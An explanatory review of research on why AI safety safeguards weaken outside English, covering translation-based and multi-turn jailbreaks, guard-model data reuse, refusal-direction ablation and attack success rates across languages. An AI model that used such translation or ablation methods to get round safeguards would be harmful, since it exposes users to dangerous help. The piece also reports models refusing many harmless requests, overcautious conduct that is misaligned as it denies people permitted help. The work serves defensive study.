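# English-Dominated Safety Data and the Multilingual Blind Spots It Gives to Several AI Safeguards at Once

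## English safety data and the safeguards built from it

Large language models can produce instructions for fraud, violence or self-harm, so the companies that deploy them add safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Guard models, which are separate classifiers, label a user's prompt or the model's response as safe or unsafe. Before release, developers run tests to find harmful requests that the model still answers. All three depend on example requests and answers, each labeled as harmful or harmless. Most of this data is in English, and much of it comes from collections that researchers keep reusing.

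Developers apply several safeguards to the same request so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This works much less well if the safeguards share a weakness, because a request that gets past one is then more likely to get past the next. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several protections fail on the same input for the same reason, as when a flood disables two backup generators in the same basement. A request in Hausa, or in a mix of Hindi and English, might cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail together in this way.

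The effect of language on safety varies widely between models. The safety benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, and its average works out to about 0.49 without the English prompts, which make up a quarter of the larger set. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the larger set. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found a larger gap between languages in three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six rarer ones, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba.

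### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in Hausa, for help with poisoning someone. In a system with all the usual protections, the message goes first to an input guard model, often a fairly small language model developers have fine-tuned on thousands of labelled prompts. The guard model returns a label, or a score that rises with the likelihood of harm, and the system blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. If the training prompts contained little or no Hausa, the score may be too low.

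The message then reaches the main model, which was trained to refuse using examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Often a second stage of training followed, in which each request came with a preferred answer and a rejected one. If nearly all of these examples were in English, whether the model refuses a harmful request in Hausa depends on how well its refusal behavior transfers from English.

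If the model answers, the answer still has to pass an output guard model trained on labelled answers. One guard model often checks both prompts and answers. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding its English-language guard model to a chat system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing) from 79.8% to 2.4%. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), which studies Polish, notes that a guard can fail by letting unsafe outputs through or by blocking harmless prompts.

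The pre-release evaluation, which came before any of this, was meant to find the weakness. Developers send the model a set of test requests, and people, a classifier or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) decide which answers were harmful. Developers cannot find a failure in Hausa with a test set that contains no Hausa, and translating the test set helps only if the scorer can also assess answers in Hausa. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a joint exercise under Singapore's AI Safety Institute that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English, and in several languages the automated judges' assessments differed materially from those of human experts.

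### How much of the data is English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known count, catalogues 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. One dataset covers 106 languages through automatic translation from English, while the other 143 together cover 31.

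This count of public datasets gives a set of 40 prompts the same weight as one of 21.5 million. It is good evidence of where researchers have put their effort, but it cannot show how much Hindi is in a company's private safety data.

Safety research also leans towards English. In 2025 Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from the main computational linguistics conferences. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found a wide and growing language gap, minimal attention even to large languages other than English, and poor documentation of which languages each study covers.

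In a newer review that looks only at languages other than English, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) examined 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025. The studies' datasets include 111 languages, but coverage is very uneven. The review sorts languages into six classes by their digital resources. 89.7% of the datasets include at least one language from the richest class, and only 7.7% include any from the poorest. Chinese appears 22 times and Burmese once. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) selected 50 relevant studies from about 1,500 search results, and they note that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

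A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets to train on, such as Igbo or Burmese. There is no agreed cut-off. Aziz and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Polish is high-resource by this rule, but *PL-Guard* calls it medium-resource, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) puts it in the low-resource group. An average for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover Czech and Latvian in one paper and Khmer and Amharic in another, so readers should check which languages are included before comparing two such figures.

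Counting by language also misses the way many people write. Code-switching means mixing two or more languages within one message or sentence. Romanised text uses Latin letters for a language usually written in another script. "Kal meeting hai, please be on time" does both, since it begins with romanised Hindi for "there is a meeting tomorrow" and ends in English. Lemofouet and colleagues stress that in African settings code-switching is an ordinary way of talking, though safety papers mostly treat it as an attack.

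### One corpus in several safeguards

Different safeguards can learn from the same data. WildGuardMix, the English dataset behind the guard model of Rao and colleagues, is easy to trace because it is public and later papers name it. Its training set has 86,759 items: 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with a response. About 87% of the items are synthetic. GPT-4 checked the labels of many of the responses. In an audit of 500 items, human annotators agreed with its harmfulness labels on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. The test set began as 1,725 prompt-response pairs, each labelled by three human annotators. Their agreement on whether a response was harmful was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. So some of the English labels are uncertain even before anyone translates the data.

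WildGuardMix was first used to train the guard model WildGuard. The second use was refusal training. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, takes 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix for its first training stage, about 5% of that stage's total. GPT-4o wrote new answers to them. Without the recipe's safety data, the smaller model's average safety score after that stage fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The third use was evaluation. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later family of open models, uses the WildGuard classifier to label the models' answers in its safety tests as safe or unsafe.

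Developers guard against the most obvious problem with such reuse, training on the test questions. The *Tulu 3* team removed 1.1% of WildGuardMix because it overlapped with their safety tests. But their filter detects shared runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), so it would miss a Thai test question whose English original is in the training set.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, then translated the corpus for a 17-language guard model and kept the English labels. The translated training data derives so directly from the English corpus that its reported size, 1.47 million, is 17 times the original 86,759. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists the translated test set among existing multilingual benchmarks. *PL-Guard* uses Polish translations of WildGuardMix both as extra training data for guard models and as one of the sets for testing them.

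The longest chain involves the refusal dataset of Krasnodębska and colleagues, which covers 12 European languages. They generated new harmful requests and kept only those that both PolyGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. After training, the same two guards scored the results, and GPT-4o-mini decided where they disagreed. A manual audit of 1,200 samples found every refusal valid, which is reassuring about the dataset's contents. The audit did not cover harmful requests that either guard missed, because the filter had already removed them.

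Reuse of safety data is common. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, multilingual test sets rely mainly on translated English data. Mustafa and Wu conclude that multilingual safety tools often inherit the training distributions of their source datasets. Reuse saves money and makes results comparable, but if the English original omits a kind of harm, the guard model, the refusal examples and the test can all omit it too, and the test then gives a good score despite the gap.

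Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any commercial chatbot has this exact problem. *Tulu 3* reports that, as of November 2024, none of the top 50 models on a popular public leaderboard had openly available data from this stage of training.

### Measuring misses and false alarms

Suppose 1,000 messages in Yoruba reach a guard model, and 100 of them are harmful. The model flags 80 messages, of which 60 are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 60 of 80, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

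F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Low recall lets harm through, while low precision blocks people with innocent questions. F1 alone does not show which of the two went wrong.

All three figures depend on where the developers set the threshold, but AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not. Evaluators compute it by plotting precision against recall at every threshold and taking the area under the curve. A guard model that scores every harmful message above every harmless one gets 1.0, while random scores get roughly the share of harmful messages, in this case 0.10. But if all Yoruba messages score lower than their English equivalents and the harmful ones still rank on top, AUPRC for Yoruba stays high even though a guard model whose threshold suits English may flag almost none of the Yoruba messages.

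Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from the main model or from the system as a whole. For example, 80 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests make a rate of 8%. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) criticizes aggregate figures for often mixing the effects of the prompts, the model, the attacker's budget and the language.

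### Three reasons a harmful request gets through

A harmful answer in Hausa can have at least three causes, and from the outside they look alike.

The system may understand the language poorly. A guard model trained on very little Hausa may not recognize that a message is about poison. More Hausa text in general training should help, even if none of it concerns safety.

A system may also understand a request well enough and still not treat it as harmful. Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation. They took a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts in high-resource languages, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and used the difference as a direction for scoring new prompts. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, including many cases where the model went on to answer. But scores in low-resource languages were shifted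 downwards, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range where the model refuses. Artificially adding the missing amount restored many refusals. The models still answered some prompts, so this explanation is incomplete even for the three small models in the study. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* proposes a related hypothesis, that some failures are specific to particular prompts in particular languages rather than the result of weak ability or a language being hard in general.

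The third possibility is that the harm is local and the English data never contained it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes such cultural weaknesses, which involve idioms, local institutions and regional norms, from linguistic ones. Taiwan is a clear example because Mandarin is a high-resource language. Hsu and colleagues wrote 400 test prompts around Taiwanese harms, such as a scam in which the fraudster offers to cancel an instalment plan through a cash machine. Their own guard model beat IBM's general-purpose Granite Guardian 3.3 by 0.17 in F1 overall and by 0.66 on scams. Some of that lead must come from the same team having defined the harm categories, built the test and trained its model on those categories, but the 0.66 gap is too large for that alone to explain.

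A rough way to tell the causes apart is to translate the missed request into English and send it again. If the system now blocks it, the problem was the language, through either of the first two causes, and checking the model's internal scores or its grasp of harmless questions in that language can help separate them. If the English version also gets through, the safeguards probably lack the concept, which is the third cause. The check is imperfect because a translator may drop the slang that made the message harmful, or spell out a threat that the original only hinted at. The third cause is also the most likely to affect every safeguard at once, since a scam that no English corpus describes is missing from the guard model's training data, the refusal examples and the release test.

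## Refusal training outside English

Refusal training has some effect even in languages it includes no examples of. A model that learned from English examples to refuse a request for a bomb recipe will usually refuse it in Italian too, because it learned both languages from general text and represents the two requests in similar ways. Researchers measure this transfer by sending the same harmful requests in several languages and comparing the answers. In 2023, refusals appeared to be weaker in rarer languages. Results from 2026 are more mixed, with some studies reporting large gaps between languages and others small ones. In one of the largest studies, more than a third of the tested systems were least safe in English.

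### The first tests, on models now out of date

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) got past the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages. They told OpenAI before publishing. They published because the attack needed only existing translation services, so people with bad intentions would find it anyway.

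Two test sets from 2023 are still in use. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It has 315 requests in English and nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, with about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, in *All Languages Matter*. All four models they tested on XSafety were much less safe outside English, especially in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. Changing the prompt helped a good deal, and in Russian, the best case, it cut unsafe answers from 13.0% to 2.7%.

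The models in these tests, such as GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, are several generations old, so the rates can't be used to judge current products. A year later, *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) compared five European languages and found the first sign that English prompts don't always get the safest answers. Llama 3.1 gave safe answers 98.7% of the time overall, but did so for only 55% of English prompts about criminal propaganda, compared with 96.5% of German ones.

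### Separating the model, the request and the language

An attack success rate of 20% in Swahili could mean that the model's safeguards are weak in general, that the requests are unusually hard to recognize as harmful, or that something goes wrong specifically in Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford, tries to separate these explanations using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Given exam results from enough pupils on enough questions, the method can estimate both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty. In this study the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct.

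The team tested 61 configurations from five families of commercial models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. A configuration is one model at one sampling setting, and the settings differ mainly in how random the answers are. Each configuration answered all 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe, and its verdicts on a sample of 300 matched those of human annotators at least 93% of the time.

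The probability that a model answers a request safely in a given language is then

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the model's general safety, measured in English.
- δ is how much this model's safety changes in this language. A negative value means that it is less safe there than in English.
- β is how hard the request is to answer safely in English.
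- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds for every request and every model.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language, after allowing for everything else.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

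In an invented example, a request about stealing a car has α = 1.5 and β = −0.5, and the model has θ = 1.0. In English, α(θ − β) = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and σ(2.25) is about 0.90, so the model answers safely about nine times in ten. In Swahili, with δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.6, θ + δ falls to 0.7 and the difficulty rises to 0.3. The result is σ(1.5 × 0.4) = σ(0.6), or about 0.65. Without τ it would have been 0.82, so about 8 points of the 25-point fall come from the model and the language in general, and the other 17 from the way this request behaves in Swahili. A model with δ = +0.6 and no τ would reach 0.95 and be safer in Swahili than in English.

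The split depends on assumptions, because the responses to any one request reveal only the total. Zhang and colleagues held τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, and they used a statistical prior that shrinks the other τ values toward zero unless the data strongly support a larger one. When they replaced English with another language as the reference, the list of the 100 highest τ values changed a good deal. Two such lists overlapped by 0.38 on average, where 1 would mean identical lists and chance would give about 0.02. A high τ is therefore little more than a reason to look at a prompt more closely. The full model still predicts well, keeping most of its accuracy on a language left out of the fitting, where simple averages by language did no better than guessing.

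### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. For the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. GPT models often followed the older pattern and failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

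The count of 22 makes the effect look more widespread than it is, because most models appear at four sampling settings. The 16 Grok configurations come from about four models, and the four DeepSeek configurations probably come from one. The team also repeated the test on part of XSafety, where 22 configurations were again least safe in English, this time out of 53. But that group included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than before. Some current models clearly do worse in English, but which ones depends partly on the test set.

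One possible explanation is that English speakers wrote the MultiJail requests, and that requests lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appears on XSafety, which used Google Translate, whereas MultiJail used human translators. This is good evidence that the translation method did not cause the reversal, but weaker evidence about the choice of requests, since a translated test set still depends on what its authors thought to ask. The team does not explain what inside the models causes the reversal, but suggests that the companies may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

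There is convincing evidence that Grok was refusing harmful requests in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Javanese, rather than failing to understand them. The team had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, sort Grok's safe answers into real refusals and failures to understand. Only 2.2% were failures to understand, and correcting for them changed attack success rates by less than one percentage point. The rate in English stayed 6 to 9 points above the rate in every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from configurations that were weakest in English, and found detailed help in English where the low-resource language got short refusals. The audit did not cover the DeepSeek and Claude configurations, and it relied on a small model's grasp of Javanese, so incidental non-assistance (an answer that is harmless only because the model did not understand the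 language) could still matter elsewhere.

The study also found that models that refused requests involving one kind of harm generally refused the others. A single statistical factor explained most of the variation on MultiJail, but on XSafety the pattern only just passed the study's threshold. If one mechanism handles most refusals, then in a language it covers badly, refusals are likely to be weak for fraud, weapons and self-harm together.

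### How much bad translation explains

Bad translation could produce a language gap in either direction. A garbled request may get a harmless answer because its meaning is unclear, or it may get help because the translation hides the harm. Zhang and colleagues compared τ with several automatic measures of translation quality and found that quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

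Bad translations accounted for some of the extreme cases. Among the 50 highest τ values, the team found six severe mistranslations, including one where "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Helping with that request is harmless, so it is not a safety failure. The native speakers also reviewed 30 prompts with excellent translations and extreme τ values, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American social security numbers. Thirty prompts are too few to tell how common such mismatches are. High values were most frequent for theft, property crime and weapons, and for Javanese and Swahili.

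MultiJail counts a refusal as safe even when the request is harmless, a problem unrelated to language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

MultiJail covers only ten languages, and only a few of them are low-resource. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measured each model's bypass rate, which is the share of requests answered safely in English that the model answers unsafely in translation. Excluding requests a model already answers unsafely in English keeps its general weakness from counting as a language gap. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

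Migone acknowledges two limits. First, the models broadly agree on which language families are riskiest, but machine translation also tends to fail on those families, so their order may partly reflect bad translations. The differences between models in that order survived every control. Second, nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated their rates under three ways of choosing the English-safe requests, even though all three were meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses. These rates are therefore not a sound basis for deciding which model to buy.

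There is a commercial interest behind the work. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* describes a study of ten models and 79 languages by Welo Data, a division of the translation company Welocalize that supplies multilingual training data for AI. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots*, a company page, presents research with the same main title as the paper, and a Welo Data press notice (2026) announced that Migone would present it at a technology conference in Qatar. Because Welo Data gains when developers believe that English data is not enough, there is reason to want someone else to repeat the result, though not to dismiss it. The paper is more careful than the press notice, which calls the gap "systematic, not incidental" and singles out the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families. The paper warns that translation problems confound the ranking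 of language families.

### Four African languages, one message or many

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested jailbreaks in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, each of which makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. They machine-translated prompts into these languages, translated them back into English, and kept only those whose back-translation was unusually close to the original. This left 47 single requests from MultiJail and 55 conversations from another dataset. They sent these to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Newer versions have since replaced all seven.

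The single requests mostly failed to get harmful answers. Only DeepSeek gave such answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but with 47 prompts the differences between languages were not statistically significant. Language did affect how often the answers were irrelevant or nonsensical.

Conversations that approached the harmful goal over several messages succeeded far more often, including in English. In English, they succeeded 52.7% of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku and 83.6% against GPT-4o mini. The rates ranged from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. They were lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the answers also contained more gibberish. The English rates are high partly because the dataset consists of English conversations that had already succeeded against some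 model.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such attacks succeed. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success, and higher success rates when native speakers ran the conversations in place of a script:

| Language | Script | Native speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
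| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

The English row weakens that conclusion, because English needed no translation and success still rose by 15 points, more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Besides correcting the language, the human testers adapted each message to the model's last reply, which a script cannot do. They also worked with only three models, while the script's averages are consistent with pooled results from all seven (in Afrikaans, 267 successes in 385 conversations). Better wording probably helps an attacker, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of better tactics or easier targets.

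This seems to conflict with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that translation quality hardly matters, but the two studies measured different things. Errors add up over a conversation of several turns, which fails if the model loses track at any point, whereas a single request needs to be understood only once. Zhang and colleagues also correlated quality with τ prompt by prompt. A correlation driven by differences between four languages would also reflect anything else that differs between Afrikaans and isiXhosa, including how much text in each the models were trained on.

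### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main results, including those from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

| Study | Languages outside English | What the figure counts | Result |
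|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine, from Chinese to Javanese | Unsafe answers over ten tries per prompt | Grok: 22.0% in English, 12.3% in Bengali |
| Migone | 78 low-resource | Unsafe answers to requests answered safely in English | 21.9% to 44.4% |
| Marx and Dunaiski | Four African | Harmful answers to single, well-translated requests | Under 10% for all models but DeepSeek |
| Aziz and colleagues | Six low-resource | Harmful requests not refused | 56.1% on average |
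| *A Translational Note* | Five | Unsafe answers | 9.3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from measures that use different denominators. A model might answer 600 of 1,000 harmful requests safely in English and 400 unsafely. In Bengali, it might answer 120 of those 600 unsafely but refuse 250 of the 400 it answered unsafely in English. Its overall rate of unsafe answers would fall from 40% to 27%, making it safer in Bengali by the first measure in the table, but its bypass rate would be 20% (120 of 600). The bypass rate counts only requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language, so it cannot show a model improving outside English.

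Chance can also produce bypasses. Suppose a model answers each of a set of requests unsafely one time in five, whatever the language. If a researcher tries each request once in English and once in Hausa, about a fifth of the safe English answers will be paired with an unsafe Hausa one, even though the language made no difference. Running the English prompts twice would show how many bypasses to expect by chance alone. This matters more in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models more often gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt.

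How a study defines failure matters at least as much. Llama-3.1-8B appears in two of these studies with very different results. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals and found that it refused only 32.5% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages they tested. *A Translational Note* measured unsafe answers and reports them for only 9.3% of its translated prompts. The studies used different prompts and mostly different languages, though both included Swahili and Yoruba. Much of the gap probably arises because many answers are vague, off-topic or garbled, so they are neither refusals nor useful to an attacker. The test in *A Translational Note* is small, and no Yoruba speaker checked its Yoruba labels.

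Models can also refuse harmless requests more often outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, in eleven languages besides English. One model refused 94% of harmful requests in English but 74% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about as often in other languages as in English, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% elsewhere. A score based on harmful requests alone would miss the second problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports an extreme case in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Attacks on it almost never succeeded, but it frequently refused harmless requests in every language tested.

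The models themselves account for the rest. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, the average drop among the 12 models without perfect scores was only 0.03. A developer can evidently close most of the gap in the languages it works on, but the benchmark covers only four languages, too few to draw conclusions about Twi or Khmer. All these studies translate whole requests, while *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, also covers code-switching and transliteration.

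### The refusal direction

Researchers can inspect an open model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, which Aziz and colleagues used to score prompts. In many models, removing this direction from the activity stops most refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests, so researchers call it the refusal direction.

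*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested refusal directions in 14 languages. A direction taken from English worked almost perfectly in other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. This suggests that most languages share one refusal mechanism within a model, which would explain how English refusal training can protect Italian speakers. The models were still open to attacks in other languages because their activity separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, was the exception.

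Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction lowered the failure rate to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

Testing the removal of a direction is harder in a language where the model hardly refuses anyway. If it already complies with 92% of requests, there is little room to rise. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

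Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For Belarusian, removing the English direction raised compliance from 0.24 to 0.99, an increase of 0.75 out of a possible 0.76, so Δ was about 0.99. Removing the Tajik direction gave a Δ of zero even on Tajik prompts, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model comply less often in Bashkir. So the model has a refusal direction that works to some degree in Tajik, but researchers cannot find it from Tajik prompts and have to take it from a language in which the model has learned to refuse.

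These compliance figures are probably too high. The scorer was WildGuard, the guard model trained on English data, and every answer it did not classify as a refusal counted as compliance. In Belarusian, where compliance was 24%, the attack success rate was 16%. Tajik refusals that WildGuard missed would inflate the Tajik figure, as would gibberish. Scoring errors are less likely to explain the partial recovery after adding the English direction, since the same scorer was used on the same language before and after.

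### Two readings of the low-resource gap

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal direction remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, is based on an English collection of questions that a model should not answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these questions, then wrote a second version of each with local wording and references.

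Call the English refusal direction r_en, and let r_L be the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in another language. The share of the English direction that survives is

retained component = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. With only two numbers in each list, r_en might be (10, 0) and r_L might be (1, 6). The retained component is then 10/100, or 10%. Harmful and harmless prompts still differ quite a lot in the second language, but nearly all of the difference points somewhere that the English refusal training never used.

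In 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model the study tabulates, the retained component was below 10%, and in seven of those at least one of the two prompt versions gave a negative value. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. The local rewrites made little difference. Within each language, they pointed in almost the same direction as the literal versions, and the retained components were usually within a few points of each other. For these models, the change of language causes problems even without local idiom.

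The results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages usually still score higher than harmless ones along a direction learned from widely used languages. Part of the conflict comes from using different measures. If harmful prompts score 10 points above harmless ones in English but only 0.5 points above them in Amharic, the retained component is only 5%. Yet if scores within each group hardly vary, the two groups do not overlap and a classifier can still tell them apart perfectly.

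This cannot explain the negative values, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The studies contradict each other on this point, probably because they set up the measurement differently. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and took their main figures from layer 16 of every model. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose for each model the layer where removing the direction had the most effect, which was layer 10 in Llama and 15 in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues also changed the models' activity and saw refusals return, while Oppong and colleagues only observed the activity. The intervention is better evidence on whether small open models contain a harm signal that a developer could use.

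Oppong and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort their internal activity long before any refusal mechanism acts. The models have between seven and eight billion parameters, and their makers did not train them for safety in African languages, so the study has no comparison with a low-resource language that did receive such training. The team also estimated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase and got about 1% for both versions of the prompts, but this measure misses refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language. Still, native speakers who read the outputs found at least one case that fits the study's main claim well, in which Mistral helped with a harmful request in fluent Swahili.

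If the harmfulness signal is present but too weak, developers may need little data to make use of it. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier on the models' internal activity and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Their method strengthened the harmfulness direction when the classifier judged a prompt harmful and removed that direction when it judged the prompt harmless. In the six low-resource languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests then exceeded the rate for harmless ones by an average of 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods using the same examples. Two of the three models did well even when the team set the threshold without examples in the target language, but Llama needed them.

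### Safety and the language of the answer

Repairs of this kind can have side effects. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. For each layer and language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language of the prompt. Then they compared the directions in which these features push the model's activity.

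In Llama and Qwen, the safety and language features pointed in similar directions, especially in the late layers, where the safety features were strongest. In Gemma they stayed mostly separate. Suppressing or strengthening safety features changed the rate of harmful answers, but it also changed the fluency of the answers and sometimes their language, in one case completely. These side effects tended to be larger when the two kinds of feature were closer to each other. A developer who strengthens refusals in Hindi this way might end up with refusals that a Hindi speaker cannot read.

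Gemma was also the model that kept most of its refusals in Aziz and colleagues' tests, refusing 70.3% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. Perhaps refusals carry over better when a model stores them separately from language. But the three models differ in many other ways, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested no low-resource languages. The least-resourced of their eight was probably Hindi.

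### What open models can reveal about closed ones

Outsiders cannot make any of these measurements on GPT, Claude or Gemini because they would need access to the model's internal activity, and the companies give customers only the answers. The open models in these studies have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and are one or more generations old. Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in where their safety features lie and in how well their refusals carry over to other languages, so there is no good reason to assume that a much larger commercial model resembles any of them.

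When a commercial service declines a request in Hausa, the main model may have refused, or a separate classifier may have blocked the exchange. A researcher who sees only the final message often cannot tell which, so the rates that Zhang and colleagues and Marx and Dunaiski report may reflect the whole service as much as its refusal training. The companies could resolve this by testing their models with the classifiers switched off and publishing refusal rates by language.

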